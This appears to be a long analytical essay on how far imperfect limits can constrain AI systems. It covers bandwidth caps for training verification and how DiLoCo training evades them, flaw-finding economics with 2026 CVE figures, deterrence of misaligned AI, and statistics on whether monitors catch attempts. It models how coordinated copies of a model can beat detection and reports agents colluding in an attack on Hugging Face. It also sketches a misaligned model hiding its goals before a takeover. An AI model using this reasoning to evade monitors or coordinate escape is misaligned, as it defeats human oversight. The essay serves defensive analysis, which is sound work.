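Governments might agree to stop training large new AI models while still running existing ones, and each would want to check that the others were complying. One proposal is to cap the traffic between groups of chips, much as other caps restrict the data leaving a building. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version of this cap and tried to get round it.

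The cap relies on training a model requiring far more communication between groups of chips than inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. In large-scale training, each group works on different data, and after every step the groups exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 671 billion parameters, that comes to more than a terabyte per step. In inference, each group can answer its own users without contacting the others. A cap set between these two levels of traffic would permit inference and make training very slow, without anyone needing to read the data.

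On two machines with two chips each, training sent about a gigabyte per second from one machine to the other, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second that inference sent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried DiLoCo, a training method from 2023 in which each machine works alone for many steps before the machines combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, well above the alarm threshold of one megabyte per second.

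A hundredfold reduction shrinks the margin from 100,000 to 1,000, but the usable margin is smaller because the cap must leave room for the busiest honest work. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second, so the cap could not go much below one megabyte per second. At that speed, sending the 10 terabytes would take 116 days, compared with about an hour and a half at the two gigabytes per second that ordinary training used. Sending DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. Compared with that hour and a half, communication under the cap would take about 2,000 times as long with ordinary training, but only about 20 times as long with DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a hundredfold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive one.

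By the formula, a twentyfold margin that halves every six months lasts 26 months, but one more method as good as DiLoCo would use it up at once. DiLoCo's developers wanted to train models on poorly connected machines, not to defeat a treaty, so a limit can lose much of its margin without anyone trying to get round it.

The experiment used only four chips, and its training runs used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the ratios could be quite different in a real data centre. Some training may also fit under the cap without any trick. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would stop it. They also describe their own version as trivial to fool, because the monitoring software runs on the inspected party's own computers.

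### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

AI makes searching for gaps easier for defenders as well as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many conflicts, increased investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection, because invaders can go through the open half. Doubling the wall's length closes the border and makes the country far more than twice as hard to invade.

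Their model of software contains N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, and nobody adds new ones. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the defender has found D of the N flaws, the chance that they missed any particular one is 1 − D/N. An attacker who has found A flaws can therefore use, on average,

A × (1 − D/N)

of them. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

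| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

While the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each has found half of all the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker with fewer. If the defender finds ten flaws for every one the attacker finds, the peak number the attacker can use falls from 250 to 25, but the peak still comes when the defender has found half of all the flaws. Brian, the tester in Anderson's example, finds 1% of the bugs in a year, so he is far from that point.

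An attacker who needs only one gap cares less about the number of usable flaws than about the effort of finding one. In this model, if the defender has found D of the N flaws, that effort is N/(N − D) times what it would be if the defender had found none. It doubles when the defender has found half the flaws, and it rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. If AI cuts the effort of every search to a tenth, a defender who had found none must find 90% of the flaws to keep the attacker's effort where it was. After a second tenfold drop, the defender must find 99%.

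That is very hard to achieve for an operating system with a million bugs, but it may be realistic for a small program with ten. Removing code helps in the same way as fixing it, as Anthropic argued in its study of 25 open-source projects. In one of those projects, a setting that should only have delayed an identity check switched it off entirely, and TechRadar reports that the flaw went undetected for more than two decades.

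In some conflicts, more attacks get through as their number grows, even if the defender expands its defences in proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires two interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, 1% of the missiles get through. A hundred missiles produce one hit on average, and a thousand produce ten, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. An AI judge that misses a fixed share of harmful actions will also miss more of them as the number of attacks grows. A structural limit with a fixed number of flaws is different, because somebody could in principle close them all.

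Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. If both sides use similar tools, they will more often find the same flaws, which helps the defender in the model. In the long run, defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools found most flaws faster than programmers created new ones. But AI also writes a lot of new code. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) warns that AI assistants now produce throwaway programs with flaws that no public register will list.

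### Flaws and attacks in 2026

Security researchers register publicly known flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), one count had reached 97,664 for the year by 14 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. The security company VulnCheck counts slightly differently, and its total passed 100,000 on 13 November. Some of the rise comes from VulnCheck and the code-hosting site GitHub adding old records, but Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI. In June, an international association of security teams had forecast only about 66,000 for the whole year, Help Net Security reported.

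These counts give a rough idea of *h*. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August. If spending on the search had stayed the same, the cost per flaw would have halved about every six and a half months. But spending rose, so the cost per flaw probably fell more slowly. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the head of engineering for Google's Chrome browser credited the increase to both better models and more investment. But people tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the cost of finding a flaw of any given difficulty may have fallen faster than the average cost. An average over all software is also a poor guide to the cost of finding a flaw in a short, heavily tested program that enforces a bandwidth cap.

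Software companies found many of these flaws themselves. Google reported 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update in July. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November. Attackers were already using only one of those, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

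The number of attacks has grown more slowly. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers began using in the first half of the year. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws registered in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Flaws that AI helped to find were no more likely to be used than others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 of them, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%.

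Attackers are exploiting more flaws than a year ago, but neither of two lists of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the number of known flaws. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list in 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had added 1,363 more, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) ("Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025"). The US cybersecurity agency CISA's stricter list grew by 283 in 2026 by the autumn, compared with 245 in all of 2025.

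The figures closest to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model concern zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the defender knows about them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), 23.4% of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 were exploited on or before the day they were published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The number of such flaws per month hardly changed, with about 116 in those six months and roughly 250 in the whole of 2025.

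A likely explanation for the 2026 figures is that defenders have increased their searching much more than attackers have. In April, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is especially good at finding flaws, to only about 50 partner organisations. In the model, if the defender goes from finding 1% of the flaws to finding 2% while the attacker's effort stays the same, the number of usable flaws falls by only about 1%, and the 2026 figures fit this pattern well. It is less likely that defenders have reached the model's later stage, in which they have found most of the flaws, because they would then be finding fewer each month, and Microsoft's October total was its highest ever. The figures don't show what will happen when attackers have equally good tools.

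Some attackers have begun to use such tools. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day attack, though mistakes in setting it up probably spoiled it. There may have been earlier cases. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, but says its figures include only attacks that were detected and disclosed.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

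In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to confirm the flaw is real, write a fix and publish it, and then every user has to install it. Because of AI, finding flaws now takes much less effort than the rest of this work.

Anthropic has marked few of the findings in its public ledger of software flaws as fixed. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source projects itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that by 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed.

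VulnCheck's comparison is somewhat unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked it against Anthropic's own statistics and found that Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the findings to the software's maintainers. Even so, the maintainers had published fixes for only 629 of those, about one in eight.

Checking takes much of the time. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, but most of the other findings were still waiting for review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick runs a much smaller search and verifies every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the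 120 flaws it has reported.

Users are also slow to install fixes. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time organisations take to install one has risen from 32 days to 43. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, because they can compare the old version with the new one. Greig reports that Google attributes this year's rise in attacks mainly to people quickly exploiting flaws that have become public, and little of it to new zero-days. Clubic describes a case in which VulnCheck published flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, and the first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. A published fix makes the gap much harder to use against those who install it, but attackers can then find the gap with almost no effort and use it against anyone who hasn't.

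The backlog of unfixed flaws matters because attackers and defenders can find the same ones. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. Anthropic now considers such repeats so likely that from January 2027 it will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps the defender, who will have closed many of the flaws that the attacker later finds. But if thousands of known flaws remain open, those are the flaws an attacker with similar tools is most likely to find. The D in the model should therefore count only flaws already fixed on the machine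 under attack.

A company that runs its own structural limits can fix flaws in them more easily than Microsoft can fix flaws in its products. It doesn't have to wait for millions of customers to install a fix, and it can keep the program that enforces the limits small enough for its staff to check every report. It still depends on outside maintainers for the underlying operating system, and a flaw there may wait in a queue with thousands of others.

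### Attackers who need no new flaw

Most attackers in 2026 had little need to find new flaws, because they could use old ones. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026).

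This is encouraging for anyone who runs a well-maintained limit, but it mostly describes attackers who can choose their victims and so have no reason to spend months looking for an unknown flaw. An AI agent trying to get out of one particular sandbox has no other target, and neither does a thief who wants one developer's model weights. If the defender has closed all the known gaps, such an attacker has to find a new one, and the 2026 attack figures contain very little evidence about how much time and effort that takes.

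## Whether being caught stops the attack

If being caught ends the attack, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught on each attempt has about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. If being caught didn't end the attack, the same attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

The prospect of being caught may deter an attacker, and being caught may prevent further attempts. Prison does both to bank robbers, but it's less clear that either effect applies to an AI system, whose developer may be planning to replace it next month anyway and may be running a thousand other copies of it.

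### When an attempt is worth making

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose success is worth *V* to an attacker and capture costs it *L*. On average an attempt gains *sV* and loses *dL*, so it is worth making only if

s × V > d × L.

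With *s* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.05, success has to be worth more than 50 times the loss for an attack to be worthwhile. The same condition holds for an attacker that persists until it succeeds or is caught, since it wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *d*) and loses with probability *d*/(*s* + *d*). A cap on attempts therefore makes the harm less likely but doesn't make an attack less tempting, unless failed attempts harm the attacker even when undetected.

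For an attacker who cares only about the average outcome, doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the chance of capture. People don't seem to behave that way. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tom Tyler (2025) reviewed the research on crime and concluded that the most important factor is how likely people think they are to be punished. A secret alarm therefore deters nobody, and an attacker that overrates its skill will try anyway. AI models may not respond to risk as people do.

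Military strategists distinguish between two kinds of deterrence, a distinction that *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by punishment threatens the aggressor with losses far greater than any gain, which means a large *L* in the formula. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, which means a small *s*. Denial works even on an attacker who doesn't fear punishment.

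### An AI system with little to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein doubt that punishment can deter a capable AI system under present law. The system is its developer's property, and the developer has every reason to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the developer's. A system that already expects this, they write, gets "no marginal disincentive" from the threat of a penalty. Their argument concerns only how a goal-seeking system would behave, so it doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings.

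A model that is caught loses the difference between what it would have had if it had behaved and what it has afterwards. Suppose capture means shutdown, and the model values only its own continued operation. If it would otherwise run indefinitely, success must be worth 50 times as much as running indefinitely to justify an attempt. If it expects a 90% chance of being replaced anyway, success need only be worth five times as much, and at 99%, half as much.

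How much the threat of being caught deters a model depends largely on its goals. A model that cares only about finishing today's task loses everything if the defender stops it today, but doesn't care if it is replaced next month. A model that expects its successor to share its goals may not mind being replaced. Some models may go round a limit without considering the risk of being caught. The defender usually doesn't know which kind of model it has.

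### Proposals to give AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein describe the relationship between humans and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers') as a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

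One remedy would be a law against deleting AI systems. Salib and Goldstein show that this can work with the figures above. If humans keep the AI running but make it work for them, it might get 1,500 and they might get 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to a war worth 1,000, and the humans prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the result is fragile, because if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division gives the AI at least 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise not to delete it, since humans would profit from breaking that promise later.

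Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI that sold its work for computing time would have future income to protect. Courts could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, and could match the penalty to the offence. They would base penalties on how far a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet. This is close to von Stengel's condition that the penalty be proportional to the gain.

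Salib and Goldstein argue that an off switch that works only some of the time would still help keep an AI peaceful. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so fighting would be worth 40% of the total to each. If the switch cut the AI's chance of winning to 30%, fighting would be worth only 24% to the AI, and a smaller share of the benefits of peace would be enough to keep it cooperative.

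The obvious objection to letting an AI own property is that it makes the AI more powerful. Wealth gives it something to lose, but also money to spend on an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its wealth to become strong enough to attack at little risk, and that an AI already that strong would have no reason to trade. They would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. Enforcing those rules would again require limiting a capable system. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that society might find it very hard to take property rights away once it had granted them.

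A more modest idea is to pay misaligned models that are too weak to seize power. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a deal in which a foundation would hold money for a model's purposes. In return, the model would stop sabotaging its developer's work and report any security flaws it knew about. This would help anyone relying on an imperfect limit, because the defender would learn of gaps the model had found. The main difficulty is again that the model may not believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of the evidence a model would use to judge whether they are telling the truth. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon over promises about the distant future.

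These proposals rest on assumptions about what a misaligned AI would want and believe, and Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs in their model for illustration, so a defender would be unwise to count on *L* being large. It is safer to design limits that would hold against a model with nothing to lose, and to treat any deterrence as extra protection.

Deterring a model from attacking can also keep its developer from discovering the model's goals. Redwood Research imagines a model in 2028 that finds several security flaws in its data centre but decides that none is worth the risk of getting caught. Because it never attempts a takeover, there is no major incident, and the company's leaders ignore calls to slow down. They then deploy a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

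### A thousand attempts before anyone can respond

The 2% figure is for attempts made one at a time. If a developer instead runs a thousand copies of a model, and each makes one attempt before anyone can respond, the chance that at least one succeeds (with *s* = 0.001) is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. This is the same as for a single model that tries 1,000 times with nobody watching. The defender will detect about 50 of the attempts, but too late to stop the others.

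Copies that act together are also harder to deter. If one success makes capture irrelevant, they have a 63% chance of winning and otherwise almost certainly get caught. They then gain on average from attacking if success is worth more than about 0.6 times what they would lose by being caught, compared with 50 times for an attacker working alone. The threat of shutting down a single copy may deter them even less. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best seen as one decision-maker, and such a group could sacrifice most of its members for one success.

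The 63% also assumes that the attempts are independent. With 1,000 doors and only one unlocked, a thousand identical copies of the attacker might all pick the same door, which would give them a one in a thousand chance between them. If they can divide the doors up, one of them is certain to get in. Limiting communication between copies can therefore matter as much as limiting what each copy may do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

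### Getting back to one attempt at a time

A defender can restrict how many copies are in a position to attack at once. Suppose they act in groups of *m*, and the defender checks for alarms after each group before letting the next one start. The chance that some copy succeeds before the defender halts them all is

P = [1 − (1 − s)^m]/[1 − (1 − s − d)^m].

The numerator is the chance that a group includes a success, and the denominator is the chance that it includes a success or a capture. With one copy in each group, the formula reduces to s/(s + d).

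| Copies acting between checks | Chance that one succeeds before the defender halts them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Groups of ten are nearly as safe as single copies. Even with one attempt at a time, the contest lasts about 20 attempts on average, so a few extra attempts before each check make little difference. The defender has to keep the number of attempts between checks well below 1/d, which is 20 here.

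Developers could give a new permission to ten copies first and extend it if nothing goes wrong. But a model can behave well during the trial and wait to attack until a thousand copies have the permission. To rule that out, developers would have to keep the number small permanently, for example by letting only ten copies use the payment tool at a time.

Faster shutdown has a similar effect. If a thousand copies each make one attempt an hour, a defender who takes 90 minutes to respond to an alarm allows 1,500 more attempts, with a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. An automatic cut-off that works within a minute allows about 17 more, which adds less than two percentage points to the attacker's chance of success.

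An alarm must also stop every copy of the model, not just the one that set it off. Suppose each copy keeps trying until it succeeds or the defender switches that copy off, and each has a 2% chance of success. With 35 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, and with a thousand it is almost certain that one will. If the model runs in several data centres or at several companies, the alarm has to reach all of them.

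If an alarm set off by one copy of an AI stops every copy, false alarms become much more disruptive. If a thousand copies each take 100 actions a day, and one legitimate action in 10,000 sets off an alarm, the whole service will stop ten times a day. No company would put up with that for long. Suspending only the dangerous permission, such as access to the internet or to customers' money, would let most of the work continue while someone investigates.

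### What the defender does after a capture

Suppose a developer catches one copy, switches it off and starts another with the same weights and the same limits. Each new copy has a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught, so after 35 such rounds the chance that one has succeeded is about 50%. Those rounds involve nearly 700 attempts, which would have about the same chance of success if nobody were watching. If the developer changes nothing after a capture, detection doesn't make each attempt any less likely to succeed.

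Suppose instead that the developer learns enough from each capture to make a repair that halves *s*. The chance of success is then about 2% in the first round, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third, and the total never exceeds about 4%, however many rounds there are. A real repair might reduce *s* by more if it closes a whole class of gaps, or by much less if it blocks one route among hundreds.

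Repairing the limit does not change the model that tried to get round it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer has to decide much sooner whether to keep the model running.

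That decision is hard because most alarms don't come from attacks. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of hostile actions and only 0.1% of honest ones. If 100 actions in a million are hostile, it will flag five of them and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is genuine. A structural limit can provide clearer evidence. If the bill-paying assistant tries to pay somebody who isn't on its list, the log will record the attempt. But the developer can't tell from the log whether the cause was an honest mistake, a planted email or a hostile model, and each calls for a different response.

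Halting a model also costs money. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while most of the risk that the AI will retaliate falls on other people. The incentives can be just as lopsided when a company decides whether to act on an alarm. It loses money for every hour that a popular service is down, while other people would suffer much of the harm that a shutdown might prevent. A manager with customers waiting may therefore want stronger evidence than a cautious outsider would before halting the model.

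The formula can account for this, because *d* is the chance that the defender both notices an attempt and acts on it in time. If a monitor notices 5% of attempts but the defender acts on only one alarm in ten, *d* is 0.005 and the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% to 17%. A developer that tests its monitor and reports a 5% detection rate therefore also needs to measure how often it acts on alarms in time.

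Detection sometimes comes after the harm is done. Switching off a model does not stop a copy of its weights that is already running elsewhere, and the developer cannot impose the penalties it had threatened on that copy. Detection may still help to prevent the next theft, but only the difficulty of getting round the limit could have prevented the first.

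## Whether the cost can be measured before it is relied on

The calculations so far have used invented values, such as a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and a 5% chance of capture. A developer who wants to rely on a real limit needs real figures for these, and for the effort needed to find a gap. The obvious way to get them is to attack the limit and count how many attempts succeed and how many are caught. If an attack succeeds, the developer closes the gap and tests again, so by the time anyone relies on the limit, the latest test has usually produced no successes.

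### What 300 failed attacks show

Surgeons face the same problem. A surgeon who has operated on 300 patients without a death can't conclude that the risk of death is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple rule. If an event has happened to none of *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, its probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

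If each attack on a limit succeeds with probability *s*, all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. This equals 5% when s ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *s* were 1%, for example, 300 attacks would all fail only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees all 300 fail can be fairly confident that *s* is below 1%. But if *s* were 0.5%, they would all fail 22% of the time, so the tester can't rule out 0.5%.

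An attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds or the defender catches it wins with probability *s*/(*s* + *d*). The following results use the highest plausible *s*.

| Attacks, all failed | Highest plausible s | Chance of success if d = 5% | Chance of success if d = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |

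The real chance may be far lower, since a limit with no gap would also produce 300 failures. The table gives the most a defender can claim from the test.

The defender also has to measure *d*. If a monitor detects 15 of 300 test attacks, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. With *s* at 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is about 17% if *d* is 5% and 25% if *d* is 3%.

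A developer that runs many copies of a model needs much longer tests. If a thousand copies might all attack at once, and the developer wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be below 1%, *s* has to be below about 0.001%. Showing that takes 300,000 failed attacks, or about 150 working years if each attack takes a skilled person an hour. Software can attack that many times, but the test then only shows how well the limit holds against attacks as good as the software's.

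### Testers who are weaker than the attacker

Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the 3/n rule holds for independent trials. The rule also assumes that future cases will be like past ones. This is reasonable for patients but not for attackers, who study a system for weaknesses.

Suppose a red team tries ten different attacks 30 times each, and each attack either always works or never does. The 300 failures then provide only ten pieces of evidence. Let *s* now be the chance that a new idea for an attack works. Ten is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but solving (1 − s)¹⁰ = 5% exactly gives a highest plausible *s* of 26%. If *d* is 5%, an attacker with plenty of new ideas could have an 84% chance of success.

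The real attacker may also be more skilled than the testers. If it is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, its chance of success could still be as high as 17%, not 2%, after 3,000 test attacks have failed. The developer can't estimate that factor of ten from the test results, but can allow for it by giving the red team advantages that the real attacker probably won't have, such as the source code, extra time or a working login. This helps against criminals but is less reassuring against an attacker more capable than anyone the developer could hire. People who argue from the security mindset are worried about that second kind of attacker.

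How much a test shows also depends on what the defender had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a limit either has no gap or has one that lets 1% of attempts through, and the defender considers these equally likely. After 300 failed attacks, the probability that the gap exists falls from 50% to about 5%. If the defender starts at 90% because most limits of this kind have turned out to have such a gap, the probability falls only to 31%. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975 that testers had broken into every general-purpose system they tried, so a clean test of a large operating system should persuade people less than a clean test of a short program that counts bytes.

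### Safes rated in minutes

Manufacturers of safes measure resistance in a way buyers can understand, by how long a safe holds out against skilled people with tools. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, approves the cabinets in which federal offices keep secrets. The purchasing guide from GSA (2026) gives three ratings for a "Class 5" cabinet, each in units of one person's working time.

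| Kind of entry | Evidence left behind | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Obvious damage | 10 minutes |
| Covert | Damage that a user would miss but a qualified inspector would find | 30 minutes |
| Surreptitious | Nothing that a user or an inspector would find | 20 hours |

The definitions of covert and surreptitious entry come from the federal lock specification, GSA's *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (2011). The cabinet must resist entry without a trace for 120 times as long as it must resist brute force. A "Class 6" cabinet, which offices typically use for documents, has the same two ratings for stealthy entry but no requirement for forced entry, presumably because somebody will notice the damage. The ratings for stealthy entry are very close to the figure that defenders of imperfect limits need, which is the cost of getting through *undetected*.

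The test procedure is designed to favor the attacker. Under GSA's *Modular Vault Systems* (1990), a specification for vaults that must resist attack for 15 minutes, testers study the design and plan their methods before the test begins. They can try as many methods as they like, with up to 150 pounds of tools, and the clock stops when they rest. Commercial safe ratings work similarly. According to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, the testers have the blueprints, and the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe.

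A rating of this kind therefore measures the effort of using a gap after the attacker has had time to find it. Some structural limits would score well on such a test. For example, a thief who knows everything about a one-megabyte-per-second cap still needs 11.6 days to send a terabyte through it. A permission checker with a bug would score badly, because almost all of its protection comes from the difficulty of finding the bug, which the safe test doesn't measure.

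Ratings for safes can also expire. The lock specification requires the government to keep testing approved locks, and to take a lock off the approved list if someone develops a technique that defeats it. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* describes how GSA removed the manufacturer Fedsafes from the list in 2017 because its cabinets gave inconsistent results when re-tested. Cabinets already in use kept their approval. GSA is also retiring its oldest cabinets, some after as long as 70 years of service. The cost of finding software flaws may fall every six months, unlike the difficulty of cutting steel, so a rating for an AI system's limits would need to expire much sooner.

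Person-hours are a poor unit for measuring an AI's effort. Only a few people can work on one cabinet at a time, but if a thousand copies of a model could equally share a software attack that takes 20 hours of work, they would finish in 72 seconds.

### What it costs to buy a flaw

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring security in money. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of finding and exploiting a flaw in it. If breaking a system costs at least $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, unless the thief can reuse the same attack on ten or more victims.

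Schechter thought a market could reveal this cost. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a working attack on a rival's program. A criminal could have bought that attack for the same price, so breaking the rival's program costs at most $10,000. To show that its own program is stronger, the company offers $50,000 for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than $50,000 would have an incentive to claim the reward. To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a small reward and raise it gradually. Testers who wait for a better price risk losing the reward to somebody else.

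Schechter wrote that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do", so the proper measure is how hard real people find it to break in. A big advantage of his method over a red team is that it can draw on anyone with the talent to find a flaw, including people the company has never heard of.

But the lower bound again depends on the assumption that if nobody claims the reward, nobody can find a flaw cheaply. This assumption fails if someone who finds a flaw can sell it for more elsewhere. A person who spends $10,000 finding a flaw and sells it to a foreign government for $1 million never claims the $50,000 reward, and the company goes on believing that its program costs at least $50,000 to break. Such a buyer is easy to imagine for the weights of a leading AI model, since the strongest of RAND's five classes of attacker can spend $1 billion on an operation.

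A developer can't invite the public to attack the building that holds its weights. It could build a replica with a worthless file inside and let vetted testers try to get the file out, but the fewer people who can take part, the weaker the evidence of security if none of them reports a success. The measured price also goes out of date as flaws get cheaper to find.

### Claims that no observation could refute

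A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley (2016) therefore argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a prediction that a system will fail can come true but can never be proved false unless it comes with a date. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, yet someone who had warned that a thief would guess it could still say that this would happen eventually.

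Claims that a measure is *necessary* have the same defect. To refute the claim that no system is secure without some measure X, a critic would have to find a secure system that lacks X, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Evidence can therefore justify adding security rules but never removing them. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords would mean memorising 4,525 random bits, equivalent to 1,362 digits of π.

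The security-mindset objection can't be proved wrong if it takes the form "there is always another gap, and a sufficiently capable optimiser will find it". Herley criticises a similar phrase, "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. If AI systems failed to get past a limit for five years, the objector could still say that they weren't capable enough.

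The more modest objection, "you have not shown that this limit is enough", still holds. It involves no prediction, and it leaves the person who relies on the limit to justify doing so. Anderson's argument about Paddy and Brian also holds, because it follows from stated numbers of bugs and hours of testing, which someone could in principle check.

Defenders of imperfect limits seem to be in a better position, provided someone notices successful attacks, because a single one can refute a claim that something is *sufficient*. "This cap will stop anyone with less than $10 million from copying the weights within 100 days" would be false if one such thief managed it. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, but if nobody notices a theft, the developer will go on believing the claim. The developer would see a year without a known theft if the cap worked, but also if both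 the cap and the monitoring had failed.

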